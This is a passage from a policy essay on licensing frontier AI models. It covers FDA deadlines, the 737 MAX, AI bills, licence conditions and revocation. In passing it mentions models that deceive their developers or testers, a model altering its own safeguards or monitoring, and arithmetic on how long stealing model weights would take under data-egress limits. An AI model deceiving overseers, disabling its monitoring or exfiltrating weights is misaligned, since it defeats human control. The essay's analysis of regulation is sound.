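Officials can lose much of their power to refuse even when the legal grounds for refusal stay the same. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications, and in return the agency has agreed to act on most of them by a target date, originally 12 months after filing, or six for urgent drugs. A drug isn't approved automatically if the agency misses the date, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and an agency that kept missing its targets would risk its reviewers' salaries.

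In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that after the 1992 law, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

| What happened to the drug later | Odds ratio, just before the deadline against other times | 95% confidence interval |
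|---|---|---|
| It left the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| It received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The manufacturer dropped at least one form of it | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that if, for example, 2% of the other drugs eventually left the market for safety reasons, about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would have done so. The estimate is very imprecise because such withdrawals are rare, and the interval would allow anything from about 2.6% to 36%.

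The study doesn't prove that haste caused the problems. Reviewers may spend longest on the drugs that worry them most, and those drugs would be riskier whatever the deadline. However, the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and reviewers had spent even longer on those. FDA staff disputed some of the data in 2008. Carpenter and other colleagues published a more detailed analysis in 2012 and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

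An AI regulator would probably face more pressure than the FDA, because a frontier model can be out of date within months. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers criticised a proposed framework under which the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the force of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing.

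Another way to deal with a slow regulator is to give the developer the right to ask a court to order a decision if the regulator misses a deadline. The model would stay unreleased in the meantime. This would protect the developer from officials who delay a decision, without letting a model be approved because they failed to act.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

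The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing had a large unit of these employees. The FAA at first kept the safety assessment of MCAS for itself and later handed it to Boeing's unit. In the meantime Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and important FAA officials didn't know. A House committee reported in 2020 that 39% of the unit's members who responded to a 2016 company survey had felt undue pressure.

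The FAA kept its full legal power to refuse throughout, but it had delegated much of the work it needed to decide when to refuse. In December 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over who serves in these units and restricted delegation for new safety-critical features. Congress did not abolish delegation, and there is a reasonable case for keeping it, since the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while American air travel became extremely safe.

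Like the FAA, AI regulators will be tempted to delegate because the people who best understand a new model work for its developer. The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors would at least work for separate firms. A regulator that relies on auditors' reports still needs enough engineers of its own to repeat some of the tests, and it should probably choose which ones without telling the developer.

### When a company refuses its own model

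In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Giving up a launch is expensive, so the decision is fairly good evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously.

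In effect, OpenAI refused itself permission. It wrote the standards, ran the tests and interpreted the results, and it could have lowered the standards a week later. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and no statute required anyone outside the company to agree that the problems were gone. A rival with laxer standards could have released a worse model the same month.

OpenAI and Anthropic now give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential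 information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared its evaluators to resident bank examiners. The comparison is good with respect to access, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can restrict the bank's business. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could tell the company and publish a report, but the company could still release the model. Publicity may often be enough to prevent the release, especially if the report names a specific danger that customers and legislators can understand.

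Senator Adam Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress should require independent monitors at every company. Three days later, a coalition letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) made a similar request, because companies decide how much access to give under voluntary arrangements. Compulsory access would stop a company from removing its evaluators after a bad report, but someone with the power to refuse would still need to act on their findings.

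### S. 5616 and its 90-day review

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a U.S. Senate bill from five senators led by Mitt Romney, proposed a fairly detailed refusal procedure. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by an Under Secretary appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The bill mainly covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

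Before release, the developer would run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results. The Under Secretary could then open a review and would have to finish it within 90 days of accepting the developer's notice. The grounds for prohibiting a release were "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The office would measure these risks against what a person could do without any such model.

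The Under Secretary would have five days after a review to announce a prohibition and would have to explain it. The developer could then ask for a second review, which the office would have to put ahead of other work and finish in 90 days. The developer could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to decide. A developer that lost both reviews and an appeal could wait about 280 days for a final answer (90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90), plus the time it took to prepare its papers.

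S. 5616 would not have created a licence, because it would have barred the release of a model only if the Under Secretary had already prohibited it. A developer would have had to test its model and give notice, but not to wait for the result before releasing it. The Secretary could have narrowed this gap with a regulation requiring notice well before release. Even then, the Under Secretary would not have had to open a review, and a prohibition announced on the sixth day would have come too late.

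The Under Secretary would also have had no grounds to refuse a model that constantly deceived its own developer but gave no unusual help with weapons or hacking. The bill did not require a review before a company used a model internally, because it defined deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody.

The penalties in S. 5616 included up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model. Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

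### Bills that require a yes

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted two versions of a law that would make developers wait for a permit. *Model Legislation* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) combined permits with a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The second version, the Responsible AI Act (Center for AI Policy, 2025), exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. Under this version, an independent auditor would first have to confirm that a model's safeguards were adequate. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. Officials would use private expertise but make the final decision themselves. Neither version became a bill in Congress.

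Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) would also require approval. Developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A new cabinet department would make the decision. According to the Sanders and Casar summary, a board of experts would give the department independent scientific advice. But an advisory board can't overrule a department head appointed by the president.

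The department would have no discretion over some models, because the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Models have already deceived people in tests, so on a broad reading the department might have to refuse nearly every advanced model. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

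The Senate draft of September 2026 would have required less of developers. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test a company's products and demand proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Companies could have challenged a decision to block a model in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests, as Stan reported.

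The talks had stopped by the end of September. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said a committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The committee's top Democrat has since published her own framework (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). President Trump had suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new AI rules, because existing powers were enough.

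*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes three newer bills that go further than the Senate draft. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, which makes it a licensing law in the full sense. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, however, would set no binding federal safety standards.

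The third bill is the SAFE AI Act, outlined in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as public use, which would close one of the gaps in S. 5616. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Most of it would not take effect for 18 months, but its emergency powers would start almost at once.

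| Proposal | Who could refuse | Would a release need official approval? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Under Secretary of Commerce, with an appeal to the Secretary | No, the official would have to prohibit it | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | A new Frontier AI Administration | Yes | Never introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yes | In the House, lapses on 3 January |
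| Senate draft | The federal government, with a challenge in court | No, the government would have to block it | Talks stalled in September |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes | Introduced in the Senate, lapses on 3 January |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | It would need government testing, and the Secretary could block it | Discussion draft |

Democrats take control of Congress in January, so sponsors may reintroduce some of these bills to a friendlier audience. Trump could still veto them.

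### Capture by the industry

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. It rarely takes outright bribery, because officials depend on companies for information, spend their working lives with the companies' staff, and may hope to work for those companies one day.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence of the last effect among American patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). The examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent, granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and those patents tended to be of lower quality. A frontier AI company can offer a good examiner several times a government salary, so the temptation would be much greater.

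Companies can also influence the law before there is a regulator to capture. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023 (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*), when few other companies could have built a comparable model. Hashim wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He thought the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

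Making officials wait a long time before joining a company they have regulated would help, though it would also deter some people from applying to work for the regulator. Better rules on appeals would probably help more. Under S. 5616, only a developer could appeal, and only against a prohibition. An official who refused a model could therefore expect months of argument with expensive lawyers, while one who approved it would face no appeal. Nuclear licensing is more balanced, because people who live near a proposed reactor can ask for a hearing and oppose the licence. An AI law could let an independent public advocate appeal against approvals, and could require the regulator to publish its reasons for approving a model.

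Even a partly captured regulator may refuse a model that the developer would have released. The worst case is a regulator that approves everything the large companies submit and makes everyone else wait, since the public would then get less competition and a false sense of safety.

### Political abuse

A government that can refuse a licence can use that power against its critics. In September 1972 Richard Nixon told aides that the Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate break-in, would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included his political allies had challenged the licences of the Post's two stations in Florida. The Post kept both stations, but its share price fell and it had to pay to defend the licences.

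AI models constantly answer questions about politics, so a president might want to control them even more than two local television stations. The pressure can also be for approval. Roll Call quoted Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a president who believes that has a strong reason to want an American model approved quickly.

Narrow grounds for refusal make either kind of pressure harder to disguise. If the law lets an official refuse only because of specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, a refusal that is really about a chatbot's opinions will be hard to justify in writing, and a court can overturn it. A commission with staggered terms would add some protection, at least if the courts allow Congress to protect commissioners from dismissal.

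Rejecting a licensing law doesn't stop the government from restricting access to AI models. The export controls that halted access to two of Anthropic's models in June relied on powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. A licensing statute with stated grounds, time limits and an appeal might well constrain officials more than their existing powers do.

### Finding enough experts

Few people can judge whether a frontier model is safe, and AI companies already employ many of them. The scale of the task is manageable, though. If ten companies each released four major models a year and a regulator had 90 days to review each one, it would be reviewing about ten at once (40 × 90/365). With ten specialists on each review, it would need about 100 people, or about 50 if there were only five such companies.

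Paying the staff would be the hardest part. S. 5616 would have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules on pay and appointment, and would have required eight named agencies to each lend it at least one employee for a year. But the bill authorised only $50 million to carry out the whole Act, less than half the cost of training one leading model in 2024. Fees would be more reliable funding if the law set them in advance and the regulator received the same amount whether it approved or refused a model.

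A regulator that still can't hire enough people will either approve models it doesn't understand or let a queue build up. A queue is safer, but it would anger developers and their customers, and politicians would soon face demands for the kind of deadline that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied.

### The rule against licensing speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to require a licence for speech. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance in Lakewood, Ohio, that let the mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on public property, because nothing in it stopped the mayor from favouring friendly papers. The same rule would apply to a licensing law for AI if releasing a model counts as speech.

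It is not clear that it does. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software, challenged a rule that required a government licence to export it. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, in part because officials could delay or refuse a licence almost as they pleased. But the ruling concerned source code, which programmers write and read, and it never became binding precedent.

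Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights, because people don't use trillions of numbers to explain ideas to each other. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. A critic could answer that a language model's whole function is to produce language, and that users have a right to hear what it produces. Mark and Scher accept that text a person creates with a model is probably protected. They still expect courts to allow an approval system with proper safeguards, and think slow rule-making would be the bigger obstacle.

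The safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, that prompt court review must be available, and that the censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film. With an ordinary licence, the applicant carries the burden of proof. The NRC, for example, refused Aurora because the developer's evidence was incomplete. If courts applied *Freedman* to AI models in full, a regulator could not refuse a model for that reason alone.

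Courts have been more lenient when a permit doesn't depend on what the applicant wants to say. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without all of the *Freedman* safeguards, because the city applied the same rules whatever the event was about. A legislature would therefore be wise to base refusals on what a model can do, such as break into a power station's computers, and to exclude opinions expressed in its output from the review.

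Even then, a short time limit would make the law easier to defend in court. It would also recreate the pressure that seems to have weakened the FDA's reviews, unless the regulator had enough staff to finish a proper examination in time.

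## Conditions attached to a licence

A regulator that still has doubts about a model when its deadline arrives can approve it for a narrow use, require the developer to monitor what happens, and widen the permission later. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Frontier AI Regulation* that in many cases it may be right to release a model with safeguards, rather than without restrictions or not at all.

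In the earlier calculation, a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous had an expected value of −4.05 if its developer released it at once. Suppose the authority first permits a six-month trial with a few customers, in which a safe model gains 0.2 and a dangerous one loses 2. Monitoring exposes 90% of dangerous models, and the rest go on to general release along with the safe ones. The expected value is

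0.95 × (0.2 + 1) − 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.54.

If the developer neglects the monitoring and it exposes nothing, the last term grows from 0.5 to 5 and the expected value falls to −3.96. On these numbers, the trial is better than a refusal only if the monitoring exposes more than about 79% of dangerous models.

### What conditions can require

A licence holder has to meet some conditions before it can start the licensed activity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, but the operator could not load fuel into the first one until August 2022, when the commission accepted that the finished reactor met the criteria in its licence. These conditions are the easiest to enforce because the holder earns nothing until it complies.

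Continuing duties, such as testing a pump every month, last as long as the licence does. Somebody has to check that the holder performs them, because the holder is already earning money under the licence. Limits on scope restrict what the holder may do, where and for whom. Duties about changes require the holder to report some changes and get approval for others.

### A reactor's operating limits

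An American reactor licence has an attachment called the technical specifications. The applicant drafts them from its own safety analysis, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can add more. In an example from the commission's guidance, if the analysis uses a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch in the cooling system, that figure becomes a limit in the licence.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* also sets out what the operator must do when something goes wrong. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down, notify the NRC and find the cause, and can't restart it until the NRC agrees. Other conditions list equipment that must work while the reactor is running. If any of it fails, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the specifications allow. For example, if one of two emergency diesel generators fails,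 the operator typically has 72 hours to repair it. The operator must also test this equipment regularly, because a fault in a standby generator can go unnoticed until someone tries to start it.

The licence itself imposes the duty to shut down, so no official has to gather evidence or win a hearing first, whereas the Secretary of Commerce would have to under the FRONTIER Act. The newer rules for advanced reactors, published in the eCFR, also impose this duty through the licence.

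In July 2026 the commission proposed to relax the duties about changes. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), operators could use statistical estimates of accident risk to show that a change needs no prior approval. They could also adopt some new methods of safety analysis without prior approval if the commission had approved the programme they use to check such methods. An AI authority might want to do the same for a developer that updates its models every week, but it would be relying on risk estimates much less mature than those for reactors.

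A separate proposal would drop the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and rely on numerical limits. NRC officials said the duty had led to excessive caution at very low doses. An open-ended duty has the advantage of becoming stricter as technology improves, but the licence holder can never be sure it has done enough.

### A medicine that pharmacies could not simply dispense

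Conditions can also apply to people who don't hold the licence. Clozapine, an antipsychotic drug, can cause a severe shortage of certain white blood cells, which can lead to fatal infections. The FDA therefore required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol in a restricted distribution programme and report the results of blood tests. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (2011) lets the agency demand such a programme when it is "necessary to ensure that the benefits of the drug outweigh the risks".

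Companies ran compulsory blood monitoring for clozapine, in one form or another, from about 1990 until the FDA ended the programme in June 2025. The FDA (2025) explained that the drug still posed a danger to patients' blood, but that the programme was no longer necessary and may have kept some people from treatment. Conditions are easy to add but take a long time to remove, so an authority should probably set a date for reviewing each one.

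### Unfinished studies

Medicines offer unusually good evidence on whether companies do what their licences require, because the FDA attaches follow-up studies to most approvals and tracks them. *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) examined the 20 drugs approved in 2008, to which the FDA had attached 85 such studies. By 2013, companies had fulfilled the 26 mentioned earlier, and eight more were awaiting review. Some of the remaining 51 may not have been due yet, but the questions they were meant to answer were serious. Moore and Furberg also found that five of the drugs had acquired a new or expanded boxed warning by then, and that companies had tested the drugs with expedited review for effectiveness in a median of only 104 patients.

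Newer figures are not much better. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* shows that by 30 September 2024, companies had fulfilled 112 (35%) of the 316 studies the agency had required in fiscal year 2018. Another 75 were behind schedule, and the agency had released companies from 64, for example because a study was no longer feasible.

Delays varied a lot with the reason for the study.

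| Purpose of the required study | Open studies | Off schedule | Sanctions available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| To confirm the benefit of a drug with accelerated approval | 113 | 19 (17%) | Withdrawal of the approval by a faster procedure |
| To investigate a safety risk | 885 | 218 (25%) | Fines, or a bar on selling the drug |
| To test the drug in children | 620 | 252 (41%) | Seizure or a court order, but no fines and no withdrawal of approval |

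The FDA is unlikely to seize a drug that adults need because a study in children is late, so the threat of seizure is weak. Weak sanctions can't explain the whole difference, since children are also hard to recruit for trials. However, the paediatric studies are doing worse than the figures suggest, because when the FDA extends the deadline for one of them, it treats the new deadline as the original.

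*Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) compares study completion with the original deadlines. Of 222 paediatric studies due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 54 on time and 122 in all. New information took an average of 5.7 years to reach the drug's label when a study led to approval for children, and 8.3 years when the label change reflected a lack of safety or benefit. Companies have a commercial reason to report good news quickly, so an AI licence should set deadlines for handing over raw test results, whatever they show.

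Vague wording makes a broken promise harder to notice. Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues (2019), in *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, examined 33 new clinical trials that companies weren't legally required to run but had agreed to when the FDA approved their drugs. Public documents described each trial in a median of 42 words, and for 32 of them the approval letter didn't make clear how many patients the company would enrol. The FDA had to publish the status of 27 of these trials, but 12 had no up-to-date status in its public files. In fiscal year 2024, the FDA also never received 101 of the 750 annual status reports it was expecting from companies.

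Companies are better at meeting conditions when an approval depends on the result. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* examined 52 accelerated approvals for especially promising drugs and found that, by January 2024, companies had fulfilled half of the requirements for confirmatory studies, in a median of 27.6 months, and had not started seven of the studies. Since the end of 2022, the law has also let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, so that the company begins the work while it still needs the agency's approval.

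### Conditions for a general-purpose model

An AI authority could use the method behind the technical specifications and turn each assumption in a developer's safety case into a licence condition. If the safety case relies on staff closing abusive accounts within a day, the licence should require them to do so. *Certified Safe* proposes that "instructions for continued safety" accompany the card that permits deployment.

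**Security of the weights.** Smith would require secure facilities and hardware, controls on access to the model and programmes against disloyal staff. An inspector could compare the list of people with access against the logs, and hire a team to try to steal a dummy file. Theft may be hard to detect because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Limiting how much data can leave the data centre would slow a thief down. One trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fill two terabytes. With a limit of 10 gigabytes an hour, which is enough for more than 100 million short answers a day, copying the weights would take at least 200 hours. A thief who used a tenth of that capacity to avoid notice would need almost three months. Compressing the file would shorten both times.

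The licence might set who gets access and in what order, admitting security teams at hospitals and power companies first, other businesses after 30 days and the public later. Anthropic's Mythos 5 returned under restrictions in 2026. An inspector would check the customer list and try to open an account in the name of a fictitious company. If the account opens, the developer has broken the condition.

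**Fine-tuning by customers.** Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples, and a few harmful examples can make the model stop refusing harmful requests. The licence could require the developer to screen the examples and repeat the refusal tests before putting a new version into service. The inspector would check that each version in service has a test record, and a missing record would be a breach.

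**Monitoring of use.** Smith suggests monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. The authority could test the monitoring by sending dangerous-looking requests from ordinary accounts without warning the developer's staff. A small test would give only a rough estimate. If the developer catches 45 of 50 requests, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Monitoring also exposes customers' private conversations to software and sometimes to staff, so the condition should limit who can read them and how long the developer keeps them.

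**Incident reports.** The inspector would compare the reports with the developer's internal records and customer complaints. A breach comes to light when a journalist or an employee describes an incident that the developer never reported. Heavy penalties for the incident itself would give staff a reason to hide it. The US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots promptly report to a system run by NASA, and an AI authority could treat honest reports of minor failures similarly.

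**Repeat testing.** People keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, so Anderljung and colleagues propose repeating the risk assessment whenever significant new information appears. Testing at fixed intervals is also useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing new information. If a new danger is equally likely to appear on any day, testing every 90 days leaves it undetected for 45 days on average, even if the test always catches it. The authority should see the raw results and check that the developer tested the version customers are using.

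**Use inside the company.** Employees may let a model write software, run experiments or help train its successor long before the model is released to customers. The authority could require the company to keep a register of these permissions, and compare it with what the model can actually do on the company's computers. Outsiders would rarely see a breach, so this condition depends more than the others on resident inspectors and on legal protection for employees who report one.

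### A specimen licence

The table below gives a short set of possible conditions for M, hosted as a chat service without tools, with illustrative figures. Publishing M's weights would break several of these conditions, so the developer would first need a new decision from the authority. The last column shows what the authority would lose by agreeing to publication.

| Subject | Specimen condition | Effect of publishing the weights |
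|---|---|---|
| Opening | The holder shall not open the service until the authority has tested its security and monitoring and confirmed in writing that they are adequate. | The holder has already met it |
| Scope | The holder shall offer M only as a chat service, without tools, on approved computers. | Lapses, since anyone can run M and connect it to tools |
| Security | The holder shall keep every copy of the weights at an approved site and limit outgoing data there to 10 gigabytes an hour. | Lapses |
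| Access | For the first 30 days, the holder shall serve only organisations whose identity it has checked. | Lapses |
| Fine-tuning | The holder shall not put a fine-tuned version into service until it has passed the agreed refusal tests. | Lapses for everyone except the holder |
| Monitoring | The holder shall detect at least 90% of the authority's planted requests within 24 hours. | Lapses for downloaded copies |
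| Incidents | The holder shall report within 72 hours any case in which M gave dangerous help or a safeguard failed. | Survives, but the holder will hear of few cases |
| Testing | The holder shall repeat the agreed tests every 90 days, and within 14 days of learning of a new kind of attack, and send the authority all the results. | Survives, but the holder can't repair other people's copies |
| Internal use | The holder shall not let M alter its own safeguards or monitoring, or train another model, unless a named employee has approved the task. | Survives |
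| Changes | The holder shall obtain approval before giving M a tool or making any change outside the agreed plan. | Lapses for everyone except the holder |
| Shutdown | If M fails an agreed test, or monitoring stops for more than four hours, the holder shall suspend the service until the authority agrees to its return. | Lapses for downloaded copies |

The developer could copy some of these rules into the terms of use for the download, but it could not see who broke them. The authority would do better to set conditions that the developer must meet before publication. It could have experts remove M's refusals, fine-tune M as an attacker would, and measure how much dangerous help M then gives. It could also require the developer to host M for six months first, to learn how people try to misuse it. If M proved dangerous without its refusals, the authority should refuse publication, because no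 later condition could contain the harm.

### Conditions that serve another purpose

A developer that has spent a billion dollars on a model will agree to a lot to get it released, so officials can obtain concessions the legislature never authorised them to demand.

The US Supreme Court has limited the conditions that governments can attach to land-use permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission worried that the new house would block the view of the sea from the road, and would grant a permit only if the family let the public walk along their part of the beach. The Court struck down the condition because a path along the beach did nothing for the view from the road. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court added that the burden of such a condition must be roughly proportionate to the harm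 from the project, and that the government must show that it is.

These cases protect landowners and wouldn't bind an AI authority directly, but their reasoning applies well to AI licences. A condition should reduce a danger that would have justified refusing the licence. The burden of proof can be divided as in *Dolan*, with the developer showing that its model is safe enough and the authority showing that each condition addresses a real danger at a reasonable cost.

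A government might approve M only if M stops criticising the president's economic policy. If the licensing law is about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it would not justify this condition, because the change would not make M any less dangerous. In the United States, the condition would very probably also violate the First Amendment.

Officials would more likely ask for "balance", but they would still be deciding which answers count as balanced, and requiring balance would not make a model less capable of designing a pathogen. Officials might also argue that political manipulation is itself a danger. A legislature could reasonably agree, and let the authority forbid a developer to serve anyone who uses M to run thousands of fake accounts. Unlike a rule about M's opinion of the president, this rule would apply in the same way whichever party the accounts supported.

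A popular aim can also be improper. An authority empowered to regulate catastrophic risks shouldn't make a developer pay newspapers for training material or build its next data centre in a poor region, however good the idea, unless the legislature has said that licences may serve that purpose.

A government has somewhat more freedom to set conditions as a customer than as a licensor. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". A developer that rejects those terms can still sell to everybody else, whereas a developer without a licence can't lawfully sell to anyone.

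The hardest demands to challenge are those made informally, outside the licence. In July 2025 the Federal Communications Commission approved the sale of Paramount, the owner of the CBS television network, to Skydance, after Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. An AI developer could similarly volunteer to change its model's political answers after a private conversation with an official. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the association sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. The insurers themselves had settled with the regulator, and an AI developer waiting for approval would be just as reluctant to challenge one.

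An AI law should therefore require the authority to publish, with reasons, every condition and every promise it has relied on, and let outsiders challenge them. It should also keep the licence in force when a condition is challenged or struck down. Few developers would challenge an improper condition if winning meant switching off their model. In 1964 an English court struck down a condition requiring a company to build a road on its land and let others use it, but the company lost its whole planning permission along with the condition.

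## Suspension and revocation

If the developer of M stopped monitoring its users, the authority could fine it and let the service continue, but a large developer might simply pay the fine. A licence gives the authority a stronger response, because the authority can also revoke it.

### Four ways a permission can change or end

A licence expires when its term runs out, even if the holder has done nothing wrong. An authority amends a licence when it changes the terms but lets the activity continue, as the FDA did when it restricted Ocaliva to patients without advanced cirrhosis. Suspension stops the activity for a time, usually until the holder fixes a fault or the authority finishes an investigation. After a revocation, a holder that wants to resume the activity has to reapply and carry the burden of proof again.

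Each step needs legal grounds and a procedure for checking that those grounds exist. The grounds guard against political abuse, as they do with refusals. Without the procedure, an official could switch off a model because of a faulty test result that the developer could have explained in an hour. More severe steps should also require more serious grounds. One failed monitoring test might justify a tighter condition, good evidence that thieves are copying the weights might justify a suspension, and forged safety tests might justify revocation.

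Even a licence with an expiry date may not end until the regulator makes a decision. Under the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, if the holder applies for renewal in time, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency has finally decided on the application. The original licence of Indian Point 2, a reactor north of New York City, had an end date in September 2013. The operator had applied for renewal in 2007, so it could lawfully run the reactor for another five years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed the licence. An AI developer could keep an old model in service in the same way while an understaffed authority worked through a backlog. If Congress wanted a one-year AI licence to last only one year, it would have to write an exception into the law.

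### Notice and a second chance

The same section, 5 U.S.C. 558(c), contains the general American rule on withdrawing licences. Before an agency starts proceedings, it must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify withdrawal and give it a chance to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". The holder can therefore keep its licence by showing that it never broke the rules or by correcting the violation.

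The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives applies this rule to businesses that handle explosives. Its *§ 555.71 Opportunity for compliance* gives a business 15 days from receiving the notice to respond with facts, arguments or a proposed solution.

An agency can skip the warning if the holder broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. If M's developer had fallen behind with its monitoring because two engineers resigned, it would normally get time to catch up. If it had forged the monitoring records, it would have no right to time to comply. If somebody was copying M's weights, the authority could act without waiting for the developer's reply. These exceptions remove only the advance warning and the chance to comply, so the holder keeps any right to a hearing that other laws give it.

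A chance to correct a breach is of little use when the breach can't be undone. A developer can repair a broken filter in a week, but it can't comply with a duty to keep its model's weights secret once they are on the internet.

### A licence as property

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process, and the courts treat a licence that someone already holds as a kind of property. The leading case, *Bell v. Burson* (1971), concerned a clergyman in Georgia who drove between three rural communities for his work. A girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car. He had no insurance, so the state moved to suspend his driving licence unless he put up $5,000, and refused to consider whether he was at fault. The Supreme Court ruled that the state had to hold a hearing on fault before suspending the licence, because people may come to depend on a licence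 for their living once they have it.

A regulator can sometimes suspend a licence before holding a hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer's licence for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could act on the test result at once to protect the sport, but held that the trainer was entitled to a prompt hearing afterwards. In such cases, courts weigh the holder's interest, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's need to act.

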